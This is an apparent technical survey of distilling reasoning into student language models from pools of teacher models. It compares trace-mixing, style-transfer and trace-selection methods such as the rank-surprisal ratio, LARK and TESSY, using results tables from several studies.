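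$$p(t_j \mid s, t_{<j}) = \sum_k \omega_k\, P_k(t_j \mid s, t_{<j}), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{w_k\, P_k(t_{<j} \mid s)}{\sum_m w_m\, P_m(t_{<j} \mid s)}$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the teachers' predictions, and the weights $\omega_k$ follow Bayes' rule. The weights start at the teachers' shares and shift towards whichever teacher assigns the highest probability to the text so far.

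Suppose two teachers each supply half of the traces. At the end of a step, teacher A writes "Wait" with probability 0.20 and teacher B with probability 0.002. If the text so far gives no hint of which teacher wrote it, the best predicted probability of "Wait" is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.101. If the text is nine times as likely under A as under B, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction rises to 0.180. If it is nine times as likely under B as under A, the prediction falls to 0.022.

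The hints can be weak because they multiply. If each token is 10% more likely under A than under B, 23 tokens make the whole text about nine times more likely under A. A characteristic opening such as "Okay, let's see" could have the same effect in a word or two. If the student then writes "Wait", the odds in favour of A rise another hundredfold.

So a student that minimised this loss perfectly would start each trace in one teacher's style, with probability equal to that teacher's share of the pool, rather than blend the two. It would then continue in that style because it conditions on its own opening. This is the random choice of teacher described earlier, so keeping the styles apart avoids damage but doesn't by itself make the mixture better than the best teacher.

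When a pool divides subjects among its teachers, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s does, the student can also predict the reasoning style from the question alone. Confusion is more likely when several teachers answer the same problems.

### Where a real student falls short

A real student has limited parameters and must use some of them to store each teacher's habits and track which teacher it is following. Suppose it fails to track the teacher and predicts "Wait" with probability 0.101 at every step. Over 50 steps, teacher A would write the word about ten times and teacher B almost never, while this student would write it about five times, including in the middle of terse, B-style derivations. Neither teacher wrote text like that, so the training data doesn't show how to continue from it.

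A student that can't match all its teachers will also match the one with the longer traces more closely, since that teacher accounts for more of the total loss. Each teacher's share of the traces determines its ideal weight at the first token, but getting a teacher's habits wrong adds most to the loss when that teacher has the largest share of the tokens.

The student may also begin with one teacher's plan and drift into the other's way of carrying it out when the opening is one that either teacher might have written. It has to estimate from faint cues how much weight to give each teacher, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A perfect student wouldn't have this problem, because such an opening is a sound start in either style.

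Experiments on the first word of a trace suggest that students can hold two styles but switch between them rather crudely. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models' traces nearly always began with one of four words. Those beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than those beginning with "First" or "To", and forcing a model to start with a given word produced the same difference in length.

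The researchers then took the first 200 tokens of a finished trace, replaced only the first one, and let the model continue. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems, changing the first token to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. That one word affected the student's style more than the other 199 tokens, which still came from a trace in the long style. A student whose style depended on all 200 tokens would probably have continued in the long style.

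These students had only one teacher, so the experiment shows how a model handles two modes of reasoning, not two model families. The result still matters for a pool of teachers because the way a student opens its reasoning can affect accuracy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that making a model start with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic with altered rules, while shorter, more direct reasoning worked better on factual questions. A student that picks its opening according to each teacher's share of the training data won't necessarily pick the one that suits the problem.

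### Students take over their teacher's habits

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026) shows how completely a student can change style. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction, using explanations that Kimi K3 wrote for 40,000 reactions. They counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" before and after training.

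| Source of the text | Traces with any backtracking phrase | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 12.6% | 0.27 |

The student's rate almost exactly matched that of its training data. Two more rounds of training on its own outputs raised it only slightly, to 0.33.

However, the low rate may not be a habit of Kimi K3's. The researchers prompted it for a concise explanation of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings and gave it the correct product, which left it little to reconsider. They also trained the student on the explanations Kimi K3 returned, not on its internal reasoning. The student copied the style of that corpus, and a different prompt might have produced a corpus with much more reconsidering. The phrase count is also only a rough measure of reconsidering, and nobody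 has yet checked it against human labels.

The student learned the task even though it lost its old style. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, and a 27-billion-parameter student trained on the same explanations went from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above Kimi K3's own 57.4%. Before training, the larger model often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the shorter style probably helped. But reconsidering no longer helped the 8-billion-parameter student. When Aneesh and colleagues asked it to consider alternatives, it used more than twice as many backtracking phrases without becoming more accurate. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its wrong ones.

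Students also pick up the length of their teacher's traces. Shmidman and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on R1's traces and, separately, on GPT-OSS-120B's traces for the same problems. On MATH-500, the students of R1 wrote more than four times as many tokens as the students of GPT-OSS. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that students also keep some of their teacher's sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, which helps to identify the teacher.

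### When a foreign style lowers accuracy

In the February 2025 paper *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues popularized the idea that a student can be a poor match for good traces. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write long solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write short ones, then trained students of different sizes on each set. They averaged each student's scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

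| Student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students showed the same pattern, with long traces becoming the better choice somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers called this pattern the small model learnability gap. They also found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". That shows how much of the training goes into changing a model's style, but not that the change in style caused the lower scores. Long traces also contain harder reasoning, which a very small model may be unable to follow in any style.

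The students in that study had no long-reasoning habits to lose. Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead used Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to write long reasoning, and trained it on programming problems in several ways, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench are sets of competitive programming problems.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
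| None | 25.35 | 18.75 | 69.17 |
| Teacher's traces | 22.10 | 8.73 | 66.46 |
| Half teacher's traces, half student's | 21.95 | 11.85 | 61.56 |
| Student's reasoning, written after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.26 | 14.22 | 62.29 |
| Student and teacher writing alternately | 36.69 | 25.43 | 70.10 |

GPT-OSS-120B scores 44.61 on OJBench, more than twice Qwen3-8B's score, yet training Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS-120B's traces cut the smaller model's score by more than half. Qwen3-8B improved on every programming benchmark when it was trained instead on traces the two models wrote together, using a method called TESSY.

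A foreign teacher's effect depends on the student. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained a point or two from GPT-OSS-120B's unaltered traces. Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B before any reasoning training, also improved but stayed well below the finished model. This helps explain why foreign teachers looked so much better in the study by Yang and colleagues, who chose base models as students partly to avoid a clash with an existing style.

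A foreign style can also be harmless. One student in Shmidman and colleagues' experiment had already seen R1's traces beforehand. Its loss on R1's text was low from the start, while its loss on GPT-OSS-120B's text started much higher and fell gradually. Even so, the two versions of the student, each trained on one teacher's traces, tied at 83.3 on AIME 2025 and scored 99.0 and 98.0 on MATH-500. These are pass@8 scores, though, so they could hide a difference in reliability.

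### Competing explanations

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) argues that the damage accumulates, because a student imitating an unfamiliar style deviates slightly at each step until it reaches a point unlike anything in its training data. If each sentence had a 1% chance of going astray, about 26% of 30-sentence traces would go astray at some point, compared with 71% of 124-sentence traces. If so, the harm should be worst on problems that need long reasoning.

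In 2026, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on other models' replies to everyday chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. But some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, and the drop was larger on the harder MATH-500 levels. Little of the training data involved mathematics, and removing the few mathematical requests made no difference.

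The researchers considered four explanations. The first was that the students were imitating weaker teachers, but Qwen students also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The second was that surprising text disrupts a model, but the students' perplexity on the teacher's text only weakly predicted the damage, and lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher did less harm despite being more surprising. The third was that fine-tuning adds noise throughout the model, which should cause damage in every context, but an experiment with labels showed that the damage could be confined to one.

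The researchers favoured the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style it reasons badly in. Their best evidence is that a little extra training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its mathematical ability, so the ability can't have been lost. Starting a student's answer with text from its original version also helped. Qwen3 students that learned from replies without reasoning kept their ability when the researchers switched reasoning back on.

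This is good evidence that the damage is shallow, but weaker evidence that style is the cause, because the student's old replies restore all of its old behaviour at once, including how much working it writes out. Most of the follow-up tests used a small Llama model as the teacher, and a student could have learned from that model's chat replies to write out less working. Chen and colleagues also found that borrowing a reasoning style can help. Steering small Qwen3 models towards the style of the largest Qwen3, without any training, raised their accuracy on GPQA by 3.3 to 5.7%.

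Huang and colleagues also attribute their results to the mismatch in style, but one result in their table doesn't fit that explanation. When the student saw the teacher's answer and then wrote the reasoning in its own style, its scores still fell on both programming benchmarks. The jointly written traces also differed from the teacher's in more than style. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, joint writing scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS-120B did alone, and GPT-OSS-120B needed 64,000 tokens to match that score. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B with a limit of 40,000, so a student that had learned GPT-OSS-120B's longer reasoning on these problems may have reached the limit before finishing.

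A developer who tests the student early in training might also blame the teacher for a temporary drop in performance. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes an early, unstable stage in which a student writes long outputs without doing much useful checking, before recovering. Early testing is unlikely to explain Huang and colleagues' result, since they trained for up to nine passes over 80,000 examples.

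### Evidence from actual mixtures

All the results so far on harm from style concern a student with one foreign teacher, except for the half-and-half row in Huang and colleagues' table. The student in that row was trained on a mix of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and its own, and its scores fit the idea that a student trained on mixed styles picks one at random. On each of the four programming benchmarks, it scored two or three points below the midpoint between the untrained model's score and that of the model trained only on the teacher's traces. Yang and colleagues' random mix of 11 teachers also scored about a point below the average of its single-teacher students. In both cases the styles seem to interfere with each other a little, but most of the loss comes from including traces that make poor training data.

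Li, Yue and colleagues got a better result from mixing solutions from two Qwen teachers. They trained 3-billion-parameter students on one long solution for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 with this mix, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone. A Llama student of the same size scored two points higher with the mix than with the better of the two unmixed sets. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same ratio helped by similar amounts.

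A student that picked one of its teachers at random couldn't get this result, so something must have carried over between the short and long solutions. Perhaps the short solutions kept the student in a style it could manage while the long ones taught it to check its work. The averages are noisy because they give 30 AIME problems as much weight as a large test set. The team also reports its best mixing ratio from the same kind of test. But Qwen2.5-3B's score also rose from 61.0 to 64.7 on MATH, the largest benchmark of competition problems used.

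None of these experiments compares a mixture of similar styles with a mixture of clashing ones while keeping the teachers' quality the same. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces sentences in a student's output back to their likely origin. It looks at LIMO-v2, one student with several teachers, and reports only that the teachers influenced it to different degrees.

### Student and teacher writing alternately

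Huang and colleagues' method leaves the substance to the teacher and the connecting phrases to the student:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually beginning with something like "Okay, let's see".
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases end, and the program discards everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues from there with up to 20 tokens of its own. Another classifier finds where the substance ends, and the program again discards the rest.
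4. The two models keep taking turns until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

To train the classifiers, Huang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B mark the stylistic phrases in 100,000 segments of reasoning from each model. If a classifier finds nothing to cut, the same model generates another 20 tokens. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens.

In the earlier counting problem, the student might write "Okay, let's see", and the teacher would subtract the even numbers and the multiples of 5 from 999. If the student then wrote "Wait", the teacher might write that it had subtracted the multiples of 10 twice. But "Wait" also determines when the trace goes back to check earlier steps. Letting the student write such words therefore gives it some control over the reasoning, and the traces could lose a teacher's good habit of checking.

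The method helped more when the teacher came from outside the student's model family. Compared with training on the teacher's own traces, it raised OJBench scores by 1.1 points with Qwen3-235B as the teacher, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.7 with GPT-OSS-120B. It also worked best when the same student helped write the traces and later trained on them. When two different Qwen3 models filled these roles, scores were two or three points lower.

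A developer pooling traces from several teachers could pair every teacher with the same student, so that all the traces share one connecting style. Huang and colleagues tried their three teachers only separately, so it's unknown whether training on the combined traces would work better than training on the best single set.

### Rewriting traces in the student's style

Another option is to keep the teacher's answer and replace its reasoning. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a Qwen model to reconstruct Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning from a conversation and its final answer, while a second model learned to tell real traces from reconstructed ones. The first model then takes an answer from Claude Fable 5 and writes Qwen-style reasoning that leads to it.

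Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 coding examples with different sources of reasoning and answers. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short programming problems.

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's own | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max's own | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.15 | 60.05 |
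| Reconstructed by an earlier method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.66 | 6.61 |

The first two rows share the same questions and answers, so only the reasoning differs. Wang suspects that familiar reasoning is easier to learn from. But if a Qwen style made the difference, genuine Qwen3.8-Max traces should have done well, and they did far worse than Fable 5's. The Qwen3.8-Max traces also had different answers, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning style, and the student trained on them increasingly got stuck in loops. The rewritten traces may have helped for another reason. For instance, their reasoning may be more direct because the generator knows the answer before it starts.

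Each row comes from a single training run, and scores varied a lot within runs. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces scored 66.46 on HumanEval+ after 600 steps, 33.54 after 1,200 and 64.63 at the end. At 600 steps, it was ten points ahead of the student trained on rewritten traces. The MBPP+ result is more reliable because the student trained on rewritten traces led at all five checkpoints.

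The last row shows that rewriting can give very poor results. According to Wang, the earlier method's traces described the solution in a generic voice and often restated the answer without deriving it. Ding and colleagues' anti-distillation rewrites also lowered scores. A rewriter that starts from a wrong answer can produce a plausible argument for it. Rewriting also leaves open the question of permission, since the answers still come from a closed model.

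A developer can avoid teaching the student an unfamiliar style by starting from the student's own attempts. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model revise Qwen3-8B's drafts on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Qwen3-8B answered 58.4% of such questions correctly after training on the revised drafts, compared with 42.6% after training on its own correct drafts without edits. On a second benchmark of the same kind, which was not used for training, the scores were 68.6% and 52.1%. The researchers warn that a revision that keeps the student's wording can also keep a wrong step, so the edits need to fix the content too. This approach also loses some of the variety that a pool of teachers is supposed to provide, because the student's first idea shapes every trace.

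### Labelling each trace with its source

The easiest remedy is to add a label to the prompt, such as "teacher A" or "teacher B", and leave the traces unchanged. The label identifies the source from the first token, so the student doesn't have to infer it from the text. In the earlier example, the student should predict "Wait" with probability 0.20 under A's label and 0.002 under B's. After training, the developer can try each label on held-out problems and use the one that works best, perhaps with different labels for different subjects.

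Teacher labels remove the student's uncertainty about which style to produce, but the student still has to store every style in the same parameters. A good method learned under one label also may not be available under another. If the labels separate the teachers completely, the result is close to several single-teacher students in one model, without the transfer between teachers that may have helped Li, Yue and colleagues' mixtures.

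One of the 2026 experiments on chat replies tested this idea by training a student on an even mix of its own replies and another model's, with a different label for each source. The student kept its mathematical ability under the label for its own replies but got worse under the other. When the researchers updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on set, the separation still worked for two Qwen students but not for Llama-70B. Llama-70B's teacher was a smaller Llama model, and the researchers suggest that the two models' replies may have been too alike to tell apart.

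No published study seems to have tested source labels on reasoning traces from several model families. The data for such a test exists, because Shmidman and colleagues released their 242,000 problems with a correct trace from each of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They left mixing the two styles to future work. A developer could train one student on the mixture with labels and another without, and compare both with students trained on each teacher alone. If the labelled student matched the better single-teacher student when given that teacher's label, one model could learn both styles without harm. If it did better, the other teacher's traces would have helped it.

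## Selecting one trace per problem from the pool

A developer with several traces for each problem can train on just one. This reduces the computing needed for training, and a good choice avoids much of the harm from mixing teachers blindly. Most selection methods use the student before it is fine-tuned. The developer runs it on each candidate trace and records the probability it gives each token, which takes far less computing than fine-tuning.

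### Average surprisal

The simplest rule is to keep the trace with the lowest average surprisal. That trace is closest to what the student would have generated itself, so it should be easy to imitate.

Choosing the trace with the lowest average surprisal favours easy tokens, which teach the student little. In fine-tuning, the push towards a token is proportional to 1 minus the probability the student already gives it. This difference is 0.02 at a probability of 0.98 and 0.75 at 0.25, so the second push is more than 37 times as strong. Averaging also favours padded traces. If a trace has 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.8, adding 100 tokens of restatement at 0.1 lowers the average to 0.45 without adding any reasoning.

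Yang and colleagues tried this rule on 5,000 problems with 33 traces each. Compared with picking a trace at random, it raised Qwen3-14B's score by 3.2 points, but it changed the other four students' scores by only −0.6 to +1.4 points.

### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues add a second measurement, the token's rank, which is 1 plus the number of tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability. An improbable token can still rank near the top. For example, where a sentence could begin in ten sensible ways, the third-ranked token might have a probability of only 0.1. The researchers look for traces with many such tokens, because those traces contain text the student wouldn't usually write but easily could have.

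Their score for a trace $x$ is the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the rank of token $k$ and $s_k$ is its surprisal. For each problem, the developer keeps the trace with the lowest ratio. Three traces of three tokens each show how it works:

| Trace | Ranks | Surprisals | Average surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.33 | 7 / 4 = 1.75 |
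| B | 1, 1, 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.33 | 4 / 1 = 4 |
| C | 3, 40, 100 | 2, 6, 9 | 5.67 | 143 / 17 ≈ 8.4 |

Trace B is almost what the student would have written, so the student would learn little from it. Choosing the trace with the lowest average surprisal would still select it. Trace C is full of tokens that the student ranks very low, and imitating it would mean learning an unfamiliar way of writing. Trace A has the lowest ratio because its tokens are fairly unexpected but still among the student's top few choices.

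The formula divides one sum by the other because a few near-certain tokens would dominate an average of per-token ratios. For example, a token with a probability of 0.99999 has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.00001, so its ratio is 100,000. Dividing the sums is the same as weighting each token's ratio by its surprisal, which gives near-certain tokens almost no weight.

The limit of 100 deals with the opposite extreme, where the student ranks a token very low. In one trace by GPT-OSS-20B, the student ranked the word "trick" 1,414th. If the last token of trace C had that rank, its ratio without the limit would be about 86.

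Ratios for real traces lie much closer together, because most tokens in any trace are predictable. These are averages over whole sets of traces, measured with Qwen2.5-7B as the student:

| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank (limited to 100) | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
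| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Traces from QwQ and R1 are equally surprising to this student, but R1's tokens rank lower among the student's predictions, and R1 was the worse teacher by nearly five points. Even here, the ratio wrongly ranks GPT-OSS-20B last, although Phi-4 trained a much weaker student.

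### How well the ratio predicts a student's score

Across the 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the ratio and the student's score after training ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the five students, with a mean of 0.86. The correlation was 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.59 for average rank. The best alternative, at 0.65, was a crude formula that gives higher scores for length and for words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

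Some of that 0.86 may come from tuning the limit on ranks. The correlation was 0.70 with a limit of 50, 0.86 with 100, 0.82 with 500, and 0.70 with no limit. Yang and colleagues report these variants on the same 11 teachers they use to judge the ratio, so a new set of teachers would be a fairer test. Rank and surprisal do seem to need to be combined as a ratio, since multiplying or subtracting them gave correlations below 0.6.

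The ratio also depends less on the student than its definition suggests. When the researchers computed it with Qwen3-14B's probabilities for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79. Much of what the ratio measures is apparently a general quality of the trace rather than its fit to a particular student.

### Choosing one trace from 33

Yang and colleagues then used the ratio to build a training set for each student, with one trace for each of the 5,000 problems. The scores are averages over the four mathematics benchmarks they used to compare single teachers.

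| Student | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher | Ratio minus best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 (QwQ-32B) | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B) | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 (Qwen3-8B) | +0.6 |

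All of these gaps are smaller than two AIME problems, so they are best read as a tie with the best teacher. A tie is still useful because finding the best teacher took 33 fine-tuning runs for each student, while selecting traces by the ratio took none.

QwQ-32B wrote one in 11 of the candidate traces but between 45% and 77% of those in each selected set. Selecting by the ratio can raise scores both by favouring good teachers and by picking good individual traces. If only the teachers mattered, each student's score would be the average of its single-teacher scores, weighted by the teachers' shares of the selected set. For Qwen3-14B that average is 76.2, six points above random selection, and the actual score was 2.4 points above the average. For the other students the actual score was one to about two points above the average. So most of the benefit comes from favouring good teachers, which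 a developer can also do with a pilot.

The advantage shrank when the pool was worse. With only seven teachers and no QwQ, Qwen3-14B scored 76.8 when trained on traces selected by ratio, compared with 77.2 when trained on Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0, two points below its result with Qwen3-8B as the only teacher. Yang and colleagues didn't test sampling one good teacher several times and keeping its lowest-ratio trace, which is the obvious alternative for a developer who already has such a teacher.

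A low ratio does not indicate whether a trace is correct. Of the traces selected for Qwen2.5-7B, 81.2% had correct answers, about the same as the average across the teachers (81.6%). Removing traces with wrong answers before selection lowered the five students' mean score slightly, from 51.3 to 50.7. This fits the earlier evidence that training on many wrong traces does students little harm, but a developer who wants sound reasoning still has to filter for it.

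All the training problems were mathematical, but the selected traces also helped on GPQA's science questions, where the students averaged 40.4, compared with 35.3 under random selection. The experiment did not test whether the ratio works for selecting traces about code or science. Yang and colleagues also say they have found no theory that explains why the ratio should work.

### Choosing a teacher from 200 traces

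A developer can also use the ratio to rank teachers before paying for a full dataset. *From Weeks to Hours* objects that some student-based methods need full traces from every teacher for every problem, but a small sample seems to be enough for the ratio. Its correlation with student scores was 0.86 with 200 traces per teacher, the same as with 5,000.

Yang and colleagues tested this on six teachers, leaving out the ones that did well with nearly every student. For each student, they took the two teachers with the lowest ratios and averaged the scores those teachers produced. The average was 48.3, compared with 48.7 for a perfect choice and 45.6 for choosing by lowest surprisal.

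However, the ratio ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for all five students. That was the best of the six teachers for three of them, but Llama would have done better with R1 and Qwen2.5-3B with Nemotron-Super. The test shows that the ratio can find a good general-purpose teacher with little compute, but it is weak evidence that the ratio can match teachers to students.

### Later tests of the ratio

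Two groups published comparisons in May 2026, and the ratio did much worse in both. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) used the same kind of pool, with 33 traces from 11 teachers for each of 5,000 mathematics problems. It averaged scores on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts was right.

| Student | Random | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio | LARK |
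|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.0 | 13.2 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 41.1 |

The ratio beat random selection by a small margin for two students and did not beat it for the third. LARK, the researchers' own method, clearly performed best. It estimates how fast the student's loss would fall in training from the surprisal and the squared error of the student's predictions.

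Suppose the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.3. If the other 0.7 goes to a single other token, the squared error is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. If it is spread evenly over 70 tokens, the error is about 0.50. The surprisal is the same in both cases, but LARK scores the first case higher because one clear mistake is easier to correct. The rank-surprisal ratio gives the opposite order, because the correct token ranks second in the first case and first in the other.

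The two groups also disagree about the teachers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-OSS, Phi-4 and QwQ were the best teachers for Qwen2.5-7B on AMC problems, and that Magistral-Small and Nemotron were among the worst. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS and Phi-4 were the worst for the same model. Trace length may explain some of this. GPT-OSS and Phi-4 wrote the shortest traces in Yang and colleagues' pool, and in Yu, Zhao and colleagues' later study, choosing the longest trace for each problem left Qwen2.5-7B barely better than before training (41.5 against 40.7). A tighter limit on output length in the later study could produce both results, since a student that had learned to write long traces would reach the limit before finishing.

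Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, drew on 30 teachers for mathematics and kept only verified answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.9 over six benchmarks when the ratio was used to choose a teacher, and 41.9 when it was used to choose each answer. With GRACE, which picks a teacher by the size and variety of the training gradients its data would produce, the model averaged 56.8. GRACE had done worse than the ratio in Yang and colleagues' teacher-selection test.

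Hu and colleagues' own method, Student-Centric Answer Sampling, scored highest in the new comparison, at 60.3. It estimates how much each correct answer would change the student during training, then picks at random from the fifth of the answers with the smallest estimated changes. Always picking the answer with the smallest estimate did worse, probably because the scores are noisy. The developer trains the student on the chosen answers, scores the pool again with the updated student, and repeats.

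That preference for small changes looks like a return to low surprisal, nearly the opposite of LARK's preference. The traces LARK selected had an average token probability of 0.28, well below the pool's 0.45. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had existing tendencies, while Yang and colleagues started from base models. Some of the losing methods also did suspiciously badly. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers chosen by perplexity solved only 20.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, probably because the training damaged the student or its answer format.

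Each new method beats the others in the study that introduces it, and the ranking of the older methods changes from study to study. Proposals keep appearing. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, from November 2026, drops incorrect traces and then keeps the remaining trace whose opening sentences the student is most likely to reach by itself. A developer should test any of these scores on its own student.

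### Using the teacher's probabilities too

All of these scores are computed from the trace and the student alone, so they leave out how confident the teacher was. That matters because fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the trace. Suppose the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.05 but happened to sample it, and the student already gives it 0.40. Training then pushes the student's probability above 0.40, further from the teacher's.

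*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026) therefore favours traces with many sentences that are likely under the teacher but not under the student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the comparison works even when the two models split text into tokens differently. The researchers got the idea after finding that such sentences were more common in correct answers from students they had already trained. They then compared this selection method with random sampling, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student.

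| Teacher | Traces | Selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50,000 | Random | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| | 100,000 | Random | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| | 50,000 | By teacher and student probabilities | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 | Random | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| | 25,000 | By teacher and student probabilities | 82.5 | 71.9 |

The 50,000 selected traces did at least as well as 100,000 random ones. Each gain amounts to about one AIME problem or less, but selection did better in every comparison, including on code.

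The same experiments give another reason to doubt that easy traces are best. Traces sampled from GPT-OSS-120B at a low temperature were more uniform, and the student's training loss on them was lower. But the student scored 4.2 points higher on AIME 2025 after training on high-temperature traces. Training on the low-temperature traces first and then the high-temperature ones raised the score further, to 81.3, but used twice as much data.

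The finished 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 448,000 examples with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, scored 83.3 on AIME 2025. When Yang and colleagues selected traces by ratio, less than 1% came from GPT-OSS-120B for every student they tested. The student and the amount of data differed, but a developer who relied on the ratio alone might have rejected a teacher that can work very well.

Yan and colleagues used one teacher at a time. In a pool, a teacher that is confident about everything would score better on this measure than a more cautious one, so a developer would probably have to compare each trace with others from the same teacher.

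### Trained routers

Instead of using a fixed formula, a developer can train a small model, called a router, to assign traces. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, describe a method of this kind called QR-Distill. It trains two students together, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B:

1. One teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers each question under six prompts that ask for different styles, such as writing code, recalling facts or checking backwards from the answer.
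2. An answer filter and a model judge remove wrong and badly reasoned traces.
3. A language encoder turns each remaining trace into a vector. The router, a small network, then decides for each student whether to train on that trace.
4. The students also learn from each other, by moving their internal representations of a trace towards a weighted average of the two.

The router trains alongside the students, and an extra term in the loss penalises it for assigning every trace or none. Lei and colleagues say that it adapts to each student's current state. But its only input is the trace, so it can adapt only indirectly, through the shared training loss. Because that loss includes the surprisal of the assigned traces, the router may also learn to favour traces the student already predicts well, which is the weakness of choosing by lowest surprisal.

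QR-Distill averaged 59.2 for Mistral and 59.9 for Gemma over five benchmarks, compared with 56.8 and 54.6 for the best earlier method. The router's contribution is less clear. On the three benchmarks where Lei and colleagues removed one part at a time, Mistral averaged 69.8 with the router and 70.0 without it. Gemma dropped from 69.6 to 61.2 without the router, but most of the drop came from ANLI, where its score fell from 51.5 to 30.2. That is lower than its score before any training, so the run may have failed. Removing the quality filter hurt both students more than removing the router did.

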